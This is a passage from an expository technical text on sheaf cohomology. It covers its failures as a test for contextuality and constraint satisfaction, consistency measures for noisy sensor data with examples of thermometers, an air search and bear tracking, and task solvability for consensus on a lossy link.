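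The proof first lets two bits determine all the inputs in a way that makes an odd number of the four resulting outputs equal to 1. Running the procedure on each of the four inputs gives four equations whose right-hand sides add up to 1 modulo 2. Most of the proof is an induction on the number of sites measured, which shows that the left-hand sides add up to 0 whichever quantum system the computer uses.

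Abramsky and colleagues also sketch a proof that the contradiction gives nonzero classes for the original measurements, so one can calculate the classes on the original parts without constructing the larger model. This makes the cohomological test stronger than looking for contradictory equations on those parts. In one of their examples, the parity equations for the original measurements have a common solution, but the classes are still nonzero. They leave open whether every system in which all the classes are nonzero modulo 2 has a contradiction of this adaptive kind.

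## Failures the calculation misses and alarms it raises wrongly

A zero class does not guarantee a global section. In the Hardy model, the class of a = b = 0 is zero, but no global section contains that result.

### How negative weights hide a conflict

The class is zero because Abramsky and colleagues found integer weights for a = b = 0 that agree on every overlap:

| Part | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|
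| a, b | 1 for 00 |
| a, b′ | 1 for 01, 1 for 10, −1 for 11 |
| a′, b | 1 for 10 |
| a′, b′ | 1 for 10 |

They number the possible results from s₁ to s₁₆, so the entry for {a, b′} appears in their paper as s₆ + s₇ − s₈. We can check it against the other rows by adding up the weights for each value. The result 01 gives a = 0 a weight of 1, and 10 and 11 give a = 1 a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the first row. The result 10 gives b′ = 0 a weight of 1, and 01 and 11 give b′ = 1 a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the last row. The third row gives b = 0, as the first does, and a′ = 1, as the last does.

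The entry for {a, b′} therefore restricts to a = 0 and b′ = 0, as the result 00 would. That result is impossible on this part, but a weighted combination of the other three results has the same restrictions if one weight is negative. Without a negative weight, a = 1 could have a total weight of 0 only if 10 and 11 both had weight 0. That would leave only 01, which gives b′ = 1 and contradicts the last row. Using a different number system does not rule out the combination, because every system that allows subtraction contains −1.

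This kind of imitation is possible in any part that allows three corners of such a square and forbids the fourth. No part of the PR box is like this, and the calculation detects the box's conflict. Carù (2018), in *Towards a complete cohomological invariant for non-locality and contextuality*, adds one more possible result to the PR box, 01 on {a, b′}. The combination a = b = 1 still belongs to no global section, since a = 1 requires b′ = 1, which requires a′ = 0, which requires b = 0. But {a, b′} now allows 00, 01 and 11, and giving these results the weights 1, −1 and 1 imitates the forbidden 10, so the class of a = b = 1 becomes zero.

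Papers on contextuality call these cases "false positives" because the weights look like a global section but are not one. For someone looking for conflicts, they are missed failures.

The Hardy model and the extended PR box have some global sections, but Abramsky and colleagues also found a model that has none, where the calculation still cannot prove that none exist. The model has seven measurements, A to G, and exactly one measurement in each of the five parts below must give 1. If A gives 1, then B, D and E must give 0, which leaves {B, D, E} without a 1. If A gives 0, then either B or C gives 1. If B gives 1, then C, D and E give 0, which leaves {C, D, E} without a 1. The case of C is similar. In the table, each letter stands for the combination in which only that measurement gives 1.

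| Part | One set of weights | Another set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| B, D, E | E | D |
| C, D, E | E | D |
| A, D, F | A | A + D − F |
| A, E, G | A + E − G | A |

Both sets of weights agree on every overlap. Together they show that every part has at least one combination with a zero class, so testing any single part does not rule out a global section. The negative weights fall on F and G, which each occur in only one part, so comparing parts does not reveal the negative weights.

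Abramsky and colleagues suspected that the calculation failed on this example because of its odd layout, and conjectured that it would detect every model without a global section if the parts were symmetric and connected enough. *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (Carù, 2017) disproved this with a model of two experimenters who each have two measurements with four possible results. No local combination in the model belongs to a global section, but every one has a zero class. Carù also defined obstructions in higher cohomology groups, but proved that they do not help when the data already agree on the overlaps.

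### Testing neighbouring parts together

Carù's 2018 paper describes a method intended to prevent the imitation by choosing results on neighbouring parts together. The method builds a *joint model*, in which each old part becomes a single measurement whose results are that part's possible combinations. The new parts are pairs of overlapping old parts. Two combinations can occur together if they agree on the overlap.

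This detects the conflict in the extended PR box. To test a = b = 1, the calculation must now also fix a result on a neighbouring part such as {a, b′}. The only possible result there with a = 1 is 11, so the pair gets weight 1 and no other result on {a, b′} has any weight, including the 00 and 01 that the imitation needed. With b′ fixed at 1, the next part must have a′ = 0, and the part after that must have b = 0. This contradicts the tested value b = 1, so the class is nonzero.

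For the Hardy model, a more complicated set of weights still hides the conflict in the joint model. Carù therefore repeats the construction, taking the joint model of the joint model and so on, and detects the conflict in the third model but not the second. Carù proves that for n parts in a ring, n − 1 repetitions always detect every local combination that belongs to no global section. The Hardy model has four parts and needs three repetitions, so fewer than n − 1 repetitions are not always enough.

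Carù's result shows that cohomology can be made complete for rings, but this takes far more computation than other methods of testing them. After n − 1 repetitions, each combination in the joint model lists a result for every original part, with all but one of the overlaps already checked. This comes close to searching for a global section directly. For a ring of 100 yes-or-no measurements, the last joint model can have 2¹⁰¹ combinations on a single part, while merging the ring into triples needs only 784 combinations in total.

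Carù extends the result to models in which every conflict already appears on some ring of parts. According to Carù, every earlier model in the sheaf literature on contextuality was of this type, but a modeller usually cannot tell in advance whether a new model is. Carù conjectures, but does not prove, that enough repetitions work for every model, with the number depending on the model.

Another use of cohomology in quantum physics has a similar limitation. The n-qubit Pauli group consists of the standard measurements X, Y and Z on n qubits and their products. Some of these products have minus signs, which cause the parity contradiction in the Peres–Mermin square. Group cohomology can show whether relabelling the measurements would remove the signs. In *Contextuality in the n-qubit Pauli group*, Frembs (2026) studies a version of the theory without the signs and proves that it is still contextual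 for three or more qubits, even though one can give every measurement a consistent value.

Frembs defines noncontextuality more strictly than the existence of a global section. The definition requires a way of matching the results in each context with those in every other, so that following the matches around any loop of contexts returns every result to itself. A global section requires only one result to return to itself. A theory with no global section is therefore contextual, but a theory that has one may still be contextual.

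### Cohomological k-consistency

The same problem arises in constraint satisfaction, where the task is to give values to variables so that they meet a list of requirements. Ó Conghaile (2022), in *Cohomology in Constraint Satisfaction and Structure Isomorphism*, combines the cohomological test with k-consistency, the procedure described earlier for discarding local assignments that do not extend. The combined algorithm works as follows:

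1. List every assignment to at most k variables that breaks no requirement.
2. Discard any assignment to fewer than k variables that does not extend to each further variable. Also discard any assignment if a smaller assignment inside it has gone. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. For each remaining assignment, look for integer weights on the remaining assignments that agree on all overlaps, with weight 1 on the tested assignment and 0 on the others to the same variables. If there are none, discard the tested assignment.
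4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step discards anything. If no assignments remain, the requirements conflict.

For a fixed k, this takes polynomial time. With 100 yes-or-no variables and k = 3, there are at most about 1.3 million assignments to three variables.

For the three reviewers' requirements with k = 2, the second step discards nothing, because every value of one agent extends to every other agent. The third step discards all six assignments to pairs of agents, because each has a nonzero class, as 00 and 11 on {A, B} did in the earlier calculation. Repeating the second step then removes everything else.

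In the Hardy model, the second step correctly removes the combination a = b = 0, whose class is zero and which the third step therefore cannot remove. With k = 3, the assignment b = 0, b′ = 1 does not extend to a′, because b = 0 requires a′ = 1 and b′ = 1 requires a′ = 0. The algorithm therefore discards it. Since a = 0 requires b′ = 1, a = b = 0 then no longer extends to b′, so the algorithm discards that too. It still accepts the model as a whole, which does have global sections.

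The algorithm gives exact answers for linear equations over finite number systems. Ó Conghaile also adapts the method to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their node names. For every fixed k, the standard local method, k-Weisfeiler–Leman, cannot tell apart some of the pairs of graphs that Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed. With cohomology added, one fixed k is enough to tell such graphs apart over several important classes of structures.

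### Where the algorithm fails

In *Limitations of Affine Integer Relaxations for Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Moritz Lichter and Benedikt Pago investigate the limits of integer weights. Their main construction combines two unsolvable problems into one. In a small version, three agents each choose one of five values, two red (0 and 1) and three blue (0, 1 and 2). All the agents must choose the same colour, and neither colour has a solution. If they choose red, they must meet the reviewers' requirements, A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. If they choose blue, the requirements are A = B, B = C and C = A + 1 modulo 3.

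Each pair of agents has two possible red combinations and three possible blue ones. Giving each red combination a weight of ½ makes the weights for different pairs agree on every agent they share, and so does giving each blue combination a weight of ⅓. Neither choice uses whole numbers, but subtracting twice the red weights from three times the blue weights gives every blue combination a weight of 1 and every red one −1. These weights still agree on every shared agent, and their total on each pair is 3 − 2 = 1, as it would be for a real assignment. An algorithm that looks only for integer weights with these two properties therefore accepts a problem that has no solution.

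Fixing one local combination exposes the conflict. Giving red 00 on {A, B} weight 1 and every other combination on {A, B} weight 0 makes the blue weights disappear from the other pairs too. Only the reviewers' red requirements remain, and they conflict as before. Starting with a blue combination instead leads to a contradiction modulo 3.

Lichter and Pago replace the triangles with much larger systems on highly connected networks, so that checking small groups of variables cannot reveal the conflict either. They prove that several recent algorithms based on integer weights wrongly accept some of these unsolvable problems, even though other methods can solve this type of problem in polynomial time. Cohomological k-consistency solves all of them correctly for every k ≥ 4, because it fixes a local assignment before solving for weights.

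Lichter and Pago then change the construction so that fixing a local assignment no longer helps. Cohomological k-consistency fails on the new problem for every fixed k. The problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect any polynomial-time method to fail on it, but the proof does not assume this.

In 2017, Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that every problem with a fixed finite set of values and fixed permitted kinds of requirement is either tractable (solvable in polynomial time) or NP-complete. Their methods give a separate algorithm for each tractable problem. A single simple algorithm for all of them would be more useful, and Lichter and Pago leave open whether cohomological k-consistency, with some fixed k, is such an algorithm. They leave it open even for the *Maltsev* problems, a subclass that includes systems of linear equations.

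### When a nonzero group means nothing is wrong

In all these cases, the modeller errs by trusting a zero. A modeller can also err by treating any nonzero H¹ as a contradiction. For example, four agents A, B, C and D in a ring might each hold a pair of real numbers (x, y). The links A–B, B–C and C–D require both agents to hold the same pair. The link D–A, with matrix diag(1, −1), reverses the sign of the second number, so if D holds (x, y), A must hold (x, −y).

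The two numbers never mix, so we can calculate the cohomology of each separately.

| Number | Condition after going round the ring | Dimension of H⁰ | Dimension of H¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = x | 1 | 1 |
| y | y = −y | 0 | 0 |

The system's nonzero H¹ comes entirely from x, the number on which the agents can agree, not from the reversed sign. For example, the agents can all hold (5, 0) and meet every requirement. They can also all hold (0, 0), which is always consistent when the links are linear maps.

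H¹ does measure whether the agents can meet every set of prescribed differences between them. For x, the differences must cancel around the ring, so some sets are impossible to meet. For y, every set has exactly one solution, as in the unit-conversion example from Motta and colleagues.

On a ring where every agent and every link carries the same number of coordinates, the coboundary map is a square matrix. H⁰ and H¹ then have the same dimension, which is the matrix's size minus its rank. H¹ is therefore nonzero exactly when the agents have a consistent assignment other than zero, and software that raised an alarm for every nonzero H¹ would raise it in exactly those cases.

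Larger networks can trigger the alarm just by having many links. If ten agents each hold one number and compare it with everyone else's, H¹ has dimension 36, the number of independent loops in the network. The dimension is the same whatever numbers the agents report, even if they all agree.

The reversed sign can still cause a conflict if zero is not allowed. Suppose y must be +1 for yes or −1 for no. The four requirements then form a liar cycle, and no assignment meets them all. The real-valued H¹ is nonzero because of x, where there is no conflict, and does not detect the conflict in y. The only sign of that conflict is in H⁰, which shows that y must be zero. Shavit finds the same problem in a model of perception. For a ring of three judgements that cannot all hold, the part of the conflict that the real-valued sheaf leaves unresolved is always zero, even though the contextual fraction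 can reach 1. Shavit therefore measures the severity of a conflict by the contextual fraction.

### The group and the class

For yes-or-no requirements, the earlier method of labelling each link 0 for "same" and 1 for "different" does detect the conflict in y. The labels around the ring are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their sum is odd, so their class is nonzero. If the last link also required "same", all the labels would be 0 and their class would be zero.

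The group H¹ is the same in both cases. As Shavit points out, with labels modulo 2 it has two elements for every ring, whatever the ring's length or labels. One element is the class of all labellings that the agents can satisfy, and the other is the class of all those they cannot. The group therefore describes the kinds of conflict the model can express, and only the class of the actual labels shows whether a conflict exists.

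The class also misses disagreement between clocks when the differences are calculated from the clock readings themselves. Suppose three clocks read 0, 5 and 9 seconds. The differences are 5 and 4 for the first two links and 9 for the direct link, and 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, so the class is zero even though no two clocks agree. This happens with any readings, because such differences are always coboundaries. Shavit notes that a conflict defined in this way can never leave anything unresolved. Checking whether the differences are zero is enough to tell whether the clocks agree. The class is informative only when the values on the links come from another source, such as separate measurements or a specification.

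The table lists what one can conclude from each result. The first four rows concern sets of possible values. The last four concern linear problems in which c, a list of demands on the overlaps, satisfies δc = 0.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One local combination has a nonzero class | No global section contains that combination, but others may exist |
| Every combination on some part has a nonzero class | There is no global section |
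| A local combination has a zero class | It may or may not belong to a global section |
| Cohomological k-consistency leaves some assignments | A global assignment exists if the requirements are linear equations over a finite number system with at most k variables each; otherwise it may not |
| The class of c is nonzero | No data on the parts meet the demands c |
| The class of c is zero | Some data on the parts meet the demands c |
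| The group H¹ is nonzero | Some demands are impossible to meet, but c may not be among them |
| The group H¹ is zero | Every such c can be met |

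## Measuring disagreement when the data are noisy

Every test so far requires exact agreement, which Robinson calls "quite unrealistic" for sensors. If someone compares three clocks with a stopwatch, small timing errors alone can make the obstruction class nonzero. An engineer therefore needs to know whether ordinary measurement error could explain a disagreement.

### From readings to the nearest global section

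Robinson's paper on sensor integration describes a workflow with four stages:

1. Build the sheaf from what is known about the sensors, without using any readings.
2. Insert the readings and calculate the consistency radius, which measures how far they are from agreeing.
3. Replace the readings with the nearest global section. Robinson calls this step data fusion.
4. Calculate the cohomology of the sheaf, again without readings, to look for relationships between sensors that could cause problems in fusion.

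An *assignment* gives one value to every part and every overlap, whether or not the values agree. Take a part U and an overlap V inside it, restrict U's value to V, and measure how far the result is from the value assigned to V. The *consistency radius* of an assignment a is the largest of these distances:

c(a) = max d(ρ(a_U), a_V), over all U and V with V inside U,

where ρ is the restriction map from U to V and d is the distance between values on V.

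Sensors usually supply values only for the parts. Robinson (2020), in *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, fills in the missing values to make the radius as small as possible. If two sensors report 20 and 24 for the same quantity, the best value for their overlap is 22, and the radius is 2. Robinson calls this number a radius because the assigned value acts as the centre of a circle that contains both reports.

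The radius sets a minimum for how much fusion must change the data. Suppose we can reach a global section by changing every value by at most D, and suppose no restriction map stretches distances by more than a factor K. Changing a part's value then moves its restriction by at most K·D, and the overlap's own value moves by at most D. These two movements must close the gap between them, so no gap can be larger than (1 + K)·D. Therefore

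D ≥ c(a) / (1 + K).

For example, a thermometer reads 20, and a display that should repeat its reading shows 24. The radius is 4 and K is 1, so at least one value must change by 2 or more to make them agree. Setting both to 22 changes each by exactly 2.

### Four thermometers

Suppose four thermometers hang in the same room, and the restriction maps convert their readings to degrees Celsius.

| Thermometer | Reading | In °C | Radius without it |
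|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 °C | 20.0 | 1.90 |
| B | 68.9 °F | 20.5 | 2.00 |
| C | 293.35 K | 20.2 | 2.00 |
| D | 75.2 °F | 24.0 | 0.25 |

With all four thermometers, the best value for the overlap is 22.0 °C, and the radius is 2.00. Leaving out A, B or C hardly changes the radius, but leaving out D reduces it to 0.25, so D is probably faulty. An error in the formula that converts D's reading would produce the same numbers, so the engineer should check the formula as well as the thermometer.

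It is best to look for the fault before fusing the data. If we measure all changes in degrees Celsius, the nearest global section for the four readings is 22.0 °C, which is at least 1.5 degrees from every reading. Without thermometer D's reading, the nearest global section is 20.25 °C.

Leaving out one sensor at a time fails if two are faulty in the same way. If C also read 24.0 °C, removing any one thermometer would leave a radius of at least 1.75. Removing either pair would restore agreement, so we could not tell from the readings alone which pair was right. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which does not use sheaves, considers every combination of working and broken sensors in a neighbourhood and looks for the sensors whose removal makes the remaining readings plausible at a chosen significance level. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so this is practical only for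 small groups.

### Different versions of the radius

Papers define the radius in different ways. Dietz and Robinson multiply each distance by a weight, raise the results to the power k, add them up and take the k-th root. They usually choose k = 2, and the maximum is the limiting case k = ∞. With k = 2, the best value for the thermometers' overlap is the mean of their readings. Fitting a straight line by least squares works the same way, with the line as an unobserved value that determines every data point.

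*A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) measures disagreement by computing the standard deviation of the readings on each overlap and taking the largest. For two readings, the standard deviation is half the distance between them.

| Version | How it combines disagreements | Radius for the four thermometers |
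|---|---|---|
| Robinson | largest distance from the assigned values | 2.00 |
| Dietz and Robinson, k = 2, all weights 1 | square root of the sum of squared distances | 3.28 |
| Joslyn and colleagues | largest standard deviation on any overlap, including overlaps of pairs | 2.00 |

The radius can also depend on whether the model includes a value for the whole system. In one of Robinson's examples, two parts have the values 0 and 1, measured in units that differ by a factor of two. The radius is ½ if the model covers only the parts and their overlap, but ⅔ if it also includes a value for the whole.

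### A simulated air search

Robinson tried the workflow on data simulating the search for a crashed airliner. A field office predicts the crash site from the aircraft's last known position, its velocity and the time of the crash. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true sites before and after fusion.

| Case | Consistency radius | Error before fusion | Error after fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
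| Small random errors | 15.7 km | 16.1 km | 2.01 km |
| One radio bearing also biased by 2° | 11.6 km | 17.3 km | 8.38 km |
| The same bias and a wrong velocity | 152 km | 193 km | 74.4 km |

Fusion brought the prediction closer to the true site in all three cases, but the radius was smaller with the biased bearing than without it. The random errors also differed between the two cases, and the largest of them outweighed the bias. Robinson found the biased sensor from the individual comparisons, because only those involving that sensor had unusually large errors.

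A maximum over kilometres, degrees and hours depends heavily on the choice of units. The biased sensor was in Washington, about 1,200 km from the crash site, so an error of 2° would misplace the site by about 40 km but count as only 2 when measured in degrees. Each case was simulated only once, so the results illustrate the method but do not show how reliably it finds faults.

### Sweeping the tolerance

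The *consistency filtration* records which groups of parts agree as the tolerance gradually increases, so no tolerance has to be fixed in advance. At each tolerance, it lists the largest groups whose own radius is no greater than that tolerance. A group that agrees at one tolerance also agrees at every higher one, and adding parts to a group can never reduce its radius.

| Tolerance (°C) | Largest groups of thermometers that agree |
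|---|---|
| 0 | A; B; C; D |
| 0.10 | A and C; B; D |
| 0.15 | A and C; B and C; D |
| 0.25 | A, B and C; D |
| 1.75 | A, B and C; B and D |
| 1.90 | A, B and C; B, C and D |
| 2.00 | all four |

Any tolerance between 0.25 and 1.75 gives the same grouping, with D separate from the others. If that range were narrow, the grouping would depend on an arbitrary choice of tolerance.

Robinson proves that the filtration, unlike the exact test, does not change abruptly when the data change slightly. If a change in the readings or the restriction maps alters every group's radius by less than some amount, the levels at which groups join also move by less than that amount.

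### Tracking bears in Asheville

Joslyn and colleagues tested these methods on black bears in and around Asheville, North Carolina. They used four sources of data:

- a GPS collar on the bear;
- a GPS unit in the researcher's vehicle;
- a handheld radio receiver, which gave the researcher's position and the direction and approximate distance of the collar;
- a written description of the researcher's location, such as a road junction, which Google Maps converted to coordinates.

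The last three sources overlap in the researcher's position, and the receiver and the collar overlap in the bear's position. The data came from twelve two-hour sessions with 16 observations each. Six sessions tracked three female bears, and the other six tracked dummy collars hidden in trees.

The paper works through one moment, about five minutes into a session with a bear called N024.

| Tolerance (m) | Sources that begin to agree |
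|---|---|
| 9.48 | vehicle GPS and receiver, on the researcher's position |
| 15.90 | written description and receiver, on the researcher's position |
| 18.42 | the average spread of all three falls within the tolerance |
| 20.35 | vehicle GPS and written description, on the researcher's position |
| 464.50 | receiver and collar, on the bear's position |

The three sources for the researcher's position agree to within about 20 m, but the receiver and the collar agree on the bear's position only when the tolerance reaches 464.5 m. The tolerance needed for two positions to agree is half the distance between them, so the two positions for the bear are about 930 m apart.

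The filtration shows which comparison failed but not which device was wrong. Only two devices located the bear, so leaving out either one removes the disagreement. The evidence against the receiver was that the radius fell as the researchers approached the bears, while the disagreement about the researchers' own position showed no such trend. This fits a receiver that becomes less accurate with distance. In the N024 session, the researchers also recorded the distance to the bear as one of only a few values between 375 and 1,500 m.

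For comparison, Joslyn and colleagues fitted a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for tracking moving objects. For the N024 session, it estimated a typical error of 664 m for the receiver's location of the bear and 16 m for the collar. Unlike the radius, the filter can rank the sensors by their estimated error, but it assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the bear and the researcher move at random. It also estimated an error of only 3 cm for the receiver's own GPS, which is implausible for a handheld device. Joslyn and colleagues did not deliberately introduce any faults, so their study doesn't measure how often either method would detect one.

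### The sheaf Laplacian and its energy

The radius used by Robinson and by Joslyn and colleagues depends only on the worst disagreement. Another measure adds up all of them, using the coboundary map δ, which gives the disagreement on each edge of a cellular sheaf. The *sheaf Laplacian* is the matrix L = δᵀδ, where δᵀ is the transpose of δ. The *energy* of the data x is

xᵀLx = ‖δx‖² = Σₑ ‖ρᵥ(xᵥ) − ρᵤ(xᵤ)‖²,

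the sum of the squared disagreements over all edges. It is zero exactly when x is a global section. Researchers minimise the same quantity when they learn restriction maps from data, and reducing it step by step is also a way to repair a system.

If we convert the four readings to Celsius and compare every pair, the energy is 43.07. The three comparisons involving D contribute 42.69, or 99% of the total. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto propose finding faulty sensors this way in *The Sheaf Laplacian* (2026). They note that the method can detect a sensor whose readings are within its normal range but inconsistent with its neighbours'. D is such a sensor, since 24 °C is an ordinary room temperature.

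The energy and the worst disagreement can rank systems differently. One comparison that is off by 4 has the same energy as sixteen that are each off by 1, but the worst disagreement is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. The worst disagreement is more useful if every comparison must stay within a limit, and the energy is more useful for detecting many small errors. The energy also depends on how many comparisons the modeller includes. Leaving out the accurate thermometer A reduces the energy to 26.78, mainly because one fewer comparison involves D.

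Both measures change with the units. Using Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies the radius by 1.8 and the energy by 3.24. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* points out that shrinking the data can make the energy arbitrarily small, and so divides the energy by the squared length of x. This removes the effect of multiplying all the data by a constant, but not the effect of adding a constant. The thermometers disagree by the same amounts in kelvins as in degrees Celsius, but the ratio is about 190 times smaller in kelvins because the readings are much larger.

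### Setting a tolerance

Dividing disagreements by the expected measurement error is a better way to scale them. Dietz and Robinson give each distance a weight of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error, and use the version of the radius with k = 2. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a radius at least this large if the model is correct. If n readings vary independently and normally around a known value, the squared radius follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. If the value is estimated from the readings, the distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

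Suppose each thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The squared radius for all four thermometers is about 120, whereas noise alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. Without D, the squared radius is 1.4, which noise alone would exceed about half the time. This result is slightly too favourable because we chose which thermometer to remove after seeing the readings.

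The calculation changes if several comparisons use the same noisy value. Dietz and Robinson's main example compares the image from each of a person's two eyes with a third image of the area both eyes see. They use the chi-squared distribution that would apply if the two comparisons were independent. But an error in the shared image affects both, so large values are more common than this distribution predicts, and the test raises more false alarms than intended.

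Testing many groups of parts also increases the number of false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each group at the 0.25% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes real faults harder to detect. Dietz and Robinson leave a fuller treatment of this problem to future work.

A p-value shows only whether noise could explain a disagreement, not whether the disagreement matters. Two very precise thermometers may differ by a statistically significant 0.01 °C, which makes no difference to someone heating a room. The acceptable amount of disagreement must therefore depend on what the system is for.

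### How small disagreements add up

Even if every comparison is within tolerance, distant parts of a system can disagree widely. Suppose each thermometer in a chain of 100 reads 0.1 °C more than the one before. The radius is 0.05 °C, but the two ends differ by 9.9 °C. To make all the readings equal, at least one must change by at least 4.95 °C. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* describes the radius as the smallest change that restores a global section, but here that change is 99 times the radius. Robinson's inequality gives only a lower bound on the change needed.

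A long loop can hide a fault in a similar way. When the reported differences between three clocks were 3, 4 and 8 seconds, the loop sum was off by one second. The least-squares clock readings miss each reported difference by a third of a second. In a ring of n clocks whose loop sum is off by h, the least-squares readings miss each difference by h/n, and the sum of the squared errors is h²/n. With 100 clocks, an error of one second in a single comparison appears as an error of 0.01 seconds in every comparison.

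Checking the loop sum directly reveals the full one-second discrepancy, but the tolerance for the sum must allow for accumulated noise. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the sum of n comparisons has a standard deviation of √n·σ. For 100 comparisons with σ = 0.01 seconds, this is 0.1 seconds, so a discrepancy of one second is far too large to be chance. It could still come from a small systematic error in each comparison, because 100 errors of 0.01 seconds in the same direction add up to one second.

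The Laplacian limits how far data with low energy can be from a global section. Let λ be its smallest positive eigenvalue. The part of the data perpendicular to the global sections has an energy of at least λ times its squared length, so the squared distance from the data to the nearest global section is at most the energy divided by λ. If agents in a ring each compare a single number with their neighbors, λ is 3 for three agents and about 0.004 for 100, so the same energy allows a squared distance 760 times as large in the longer ring. Comparing every pair of the 100 agents raises λ to 100, but takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100.

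## Deciding whether a distributed system can perform its task

So far, the question has been whether data about a system fit together. In a distributed system, the parts must also act on their data. Each process, such as a server that stores one copy of a database, has only its own input and the messages it has received, but the outputs of all the processes must be valid together. For example, two servers may have to agree whether to save or cancel a payment.

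If a process has the same input and has received the same messages in two situations, it must give the same output in both, even if the other processes are in different states. Felber, Hummes Flores and Hugo Rincon Galeana turn this rule into a sheaf whose parts are the situations that the whole system might be in, rather than the individual processes.

### An unreliable link

The main example is the *lossy link*, a model that Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer studied in 1989. Two processes, a and b, work in rounds. In each round they send each other a message, and the link loses at most one of the two, so either only a's message arrives (→), only b's arrives (←), or both arrive (↔). Each process sends everything it knows and stores everything it receives. A task that is impossible under this assumption is also impossible with shorter messages.

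A *configuration* is the state of the whole system at one moment. For example, 01→ is the configuration in which a has input 0, b has input 1 and only a's message has arrived. Process a has received nothing, so it cannot distinguish 01→ from 00→. Process b has received a's input but no information about whether its own message arrived, so it cannot distinguish 01→ from 01↔.

The *indistinguishability graph* has a vertex for each configuration. An edge labelled with a process joins any two configurations that this process cannot distinguish. After one round, the four possible pairs of inputs and three possible patterns of messages give 12 configurations, which form a ring.

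### The task sheaf

A task lists the possible inputs and, for each combination of inputs, the valid combinations of outputs. The *task sheaf* is a cellular sheaf on the indistinguishability graph:

- The data at a vertex are the valid combinations of outputs for that configuration's inputs.
- The data at an edge labelled p are the outputs that process p could give in either configuration.
- The restriction map from a vertex to an edge labelled p keeps p's output and drops the others.

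A global section assigns each configuration a valid combination of outputs, with each process giving the same output in any two configurations it cannot distinguish. The processes can produce these outputs because each process's output depends only on information it has.

Processes may decide at different times, so the theorem must specify which configurations the section covers. Felber and Hummes Flores use a *cut*, a set of configurations that includes at least one from every possible run of the system. They also add edges to account for earlier decisions. Suppose that on the way to configuration g, process p passes through a state that it also has in configuration h. If p decides in that state, it cannot change its decision later, so its outputs in g and h must be the same. By the theorem, the processes can perform the task exactly when some cut, with all these edges added, has a section.

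If the processes can perform the task, each run has a first configuration where all of them have decided. These configurations form a cut, and the decisions form a section. Conversely, if a cut has a section, each process can decide as soon as it reaches a state that occurs in the cut, and give the output that the section assigns to it there. Every run reaches the cut, so every process decides, and the edges ensure that the outputs are valid together.

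A cut may need infinitely many configurations. In one of the paper's examples, both processes must output a's input, and exactly one message from a reaches b, at an unknown time. Process b can wait for the message, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough. The example also shows why the section should cover only the cut. The paper's text adds configurations in which only some processes have decided, although its formula leaves them out. While b is waiting, its state is the same whether a's input is 0 or 1, so requiring an output from b in those configurations would make a solvable task look impossible.

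On the lossy link, finite cuts are enough. Attiya, Castañeda and Nowak (2023), in *Topological Characterization of Task Solvability in General Models of Computation*, note that in models of this kind, every protocol that solves a task has a round by which all processes have decided. One can therefore check the configurations after one round, then after two, and so on.

### Consensus

In *consensus*, both processes must give the same output, and if their inputs are equal, they must output that input. After one round, a chain of configurations connects a configuration where both inputs are 0 to one where both are 1.

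| Configuration | Required outputs | Process that cannot distinguish it from the next |
|---|---|---|
| 00→ | Both inputs are 0, so both output 0 | a |
| 01→ | a outputs 0 as before, so b must too | b |
| 01↔ | b outputs 0 as before, so a must too | a |
| 01← | a outputs 0 as before, so b must too | b |
| 11← | b outputs 0 as before, but both inputs are 1, so it must output 1 | |

No section exists, so one round is not enough. More rounds make the chain longer without breaking it. In the next round, each configuration g becomes g→, g↔ or g←. Process b cannot distinguish the first two, and a cannot distinguish the last two. If a could not distinguish g from h, it still cannot distinguish g→ from h→, because it receives nothing new. The same is true of b for g← and h←. After r rounds, the configurations with inputs 0 and 1 therefore form a chain of 3ʳ configurations, and the output 0 still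 spreads from one end to the other. Consensus is impossible on the lossy link, however many rounds the processes use.

The method predates the sheaf. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) uses such a chain for the coordinated attack problem, in which two or more generals must agree on a plan but any of their messages may be lost. Each step in that chain removes one delivered message, starting from the last round. The lossy link always delivers at least one message per round, but consensus is still impossible.

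### Approximate agreement

The paper's other main example relaxes consensus. The processes may output 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and their outputs may differ by up to ¼. If their inputs are equal, they must still output that input. (The paper's formula for the valid outputs omits the limit of ¼, but its calculation uses it.)

Felber and Hummes Flores try one assignment for a single round. Along the chain, the outputs rise from 0 to ¼, ½ and ¾, but the last configuration requires 1. They point out that one failed attempt does not prove the task impossible, but the chain is too short for any assignment to work. Only three configurations have inputs 0 and 1, and the outputs can change by at most ¼ in each, so they cannot get from 0 to 1.

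Two rounds give nine such configurations, more than enough, and a simple protocol works. Each process starts with its input as its current value. Whenever it receives the other's value, it moves its own value two-thirds of the way towards the one received. The table shows the first round with inputs 0 and 1.

| Messages that arrive | a's new value | b's new value |
|---|---|---|
| → | 0 | ⅓ |
| ↔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
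| ← | ⅔ | 1 |

In every case, the difference between the processes' values shrinks to a third each round. After two rounds it is 1/9. If each process then rounds its value to the nearest quarter, their outputs are either the same or ¼ apart.

If any output between 0 and 1 is allowed, r rounds can bring the processes' outputs to within 1/3ʳ of each other. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap in r rounds, because the outputs must get from 0 to 1 in 3ʳ steps. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore takes five rounds. Consensus requires a tolerance of 0, which no number of rounds can achieve.

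### Where the cohomology misleads

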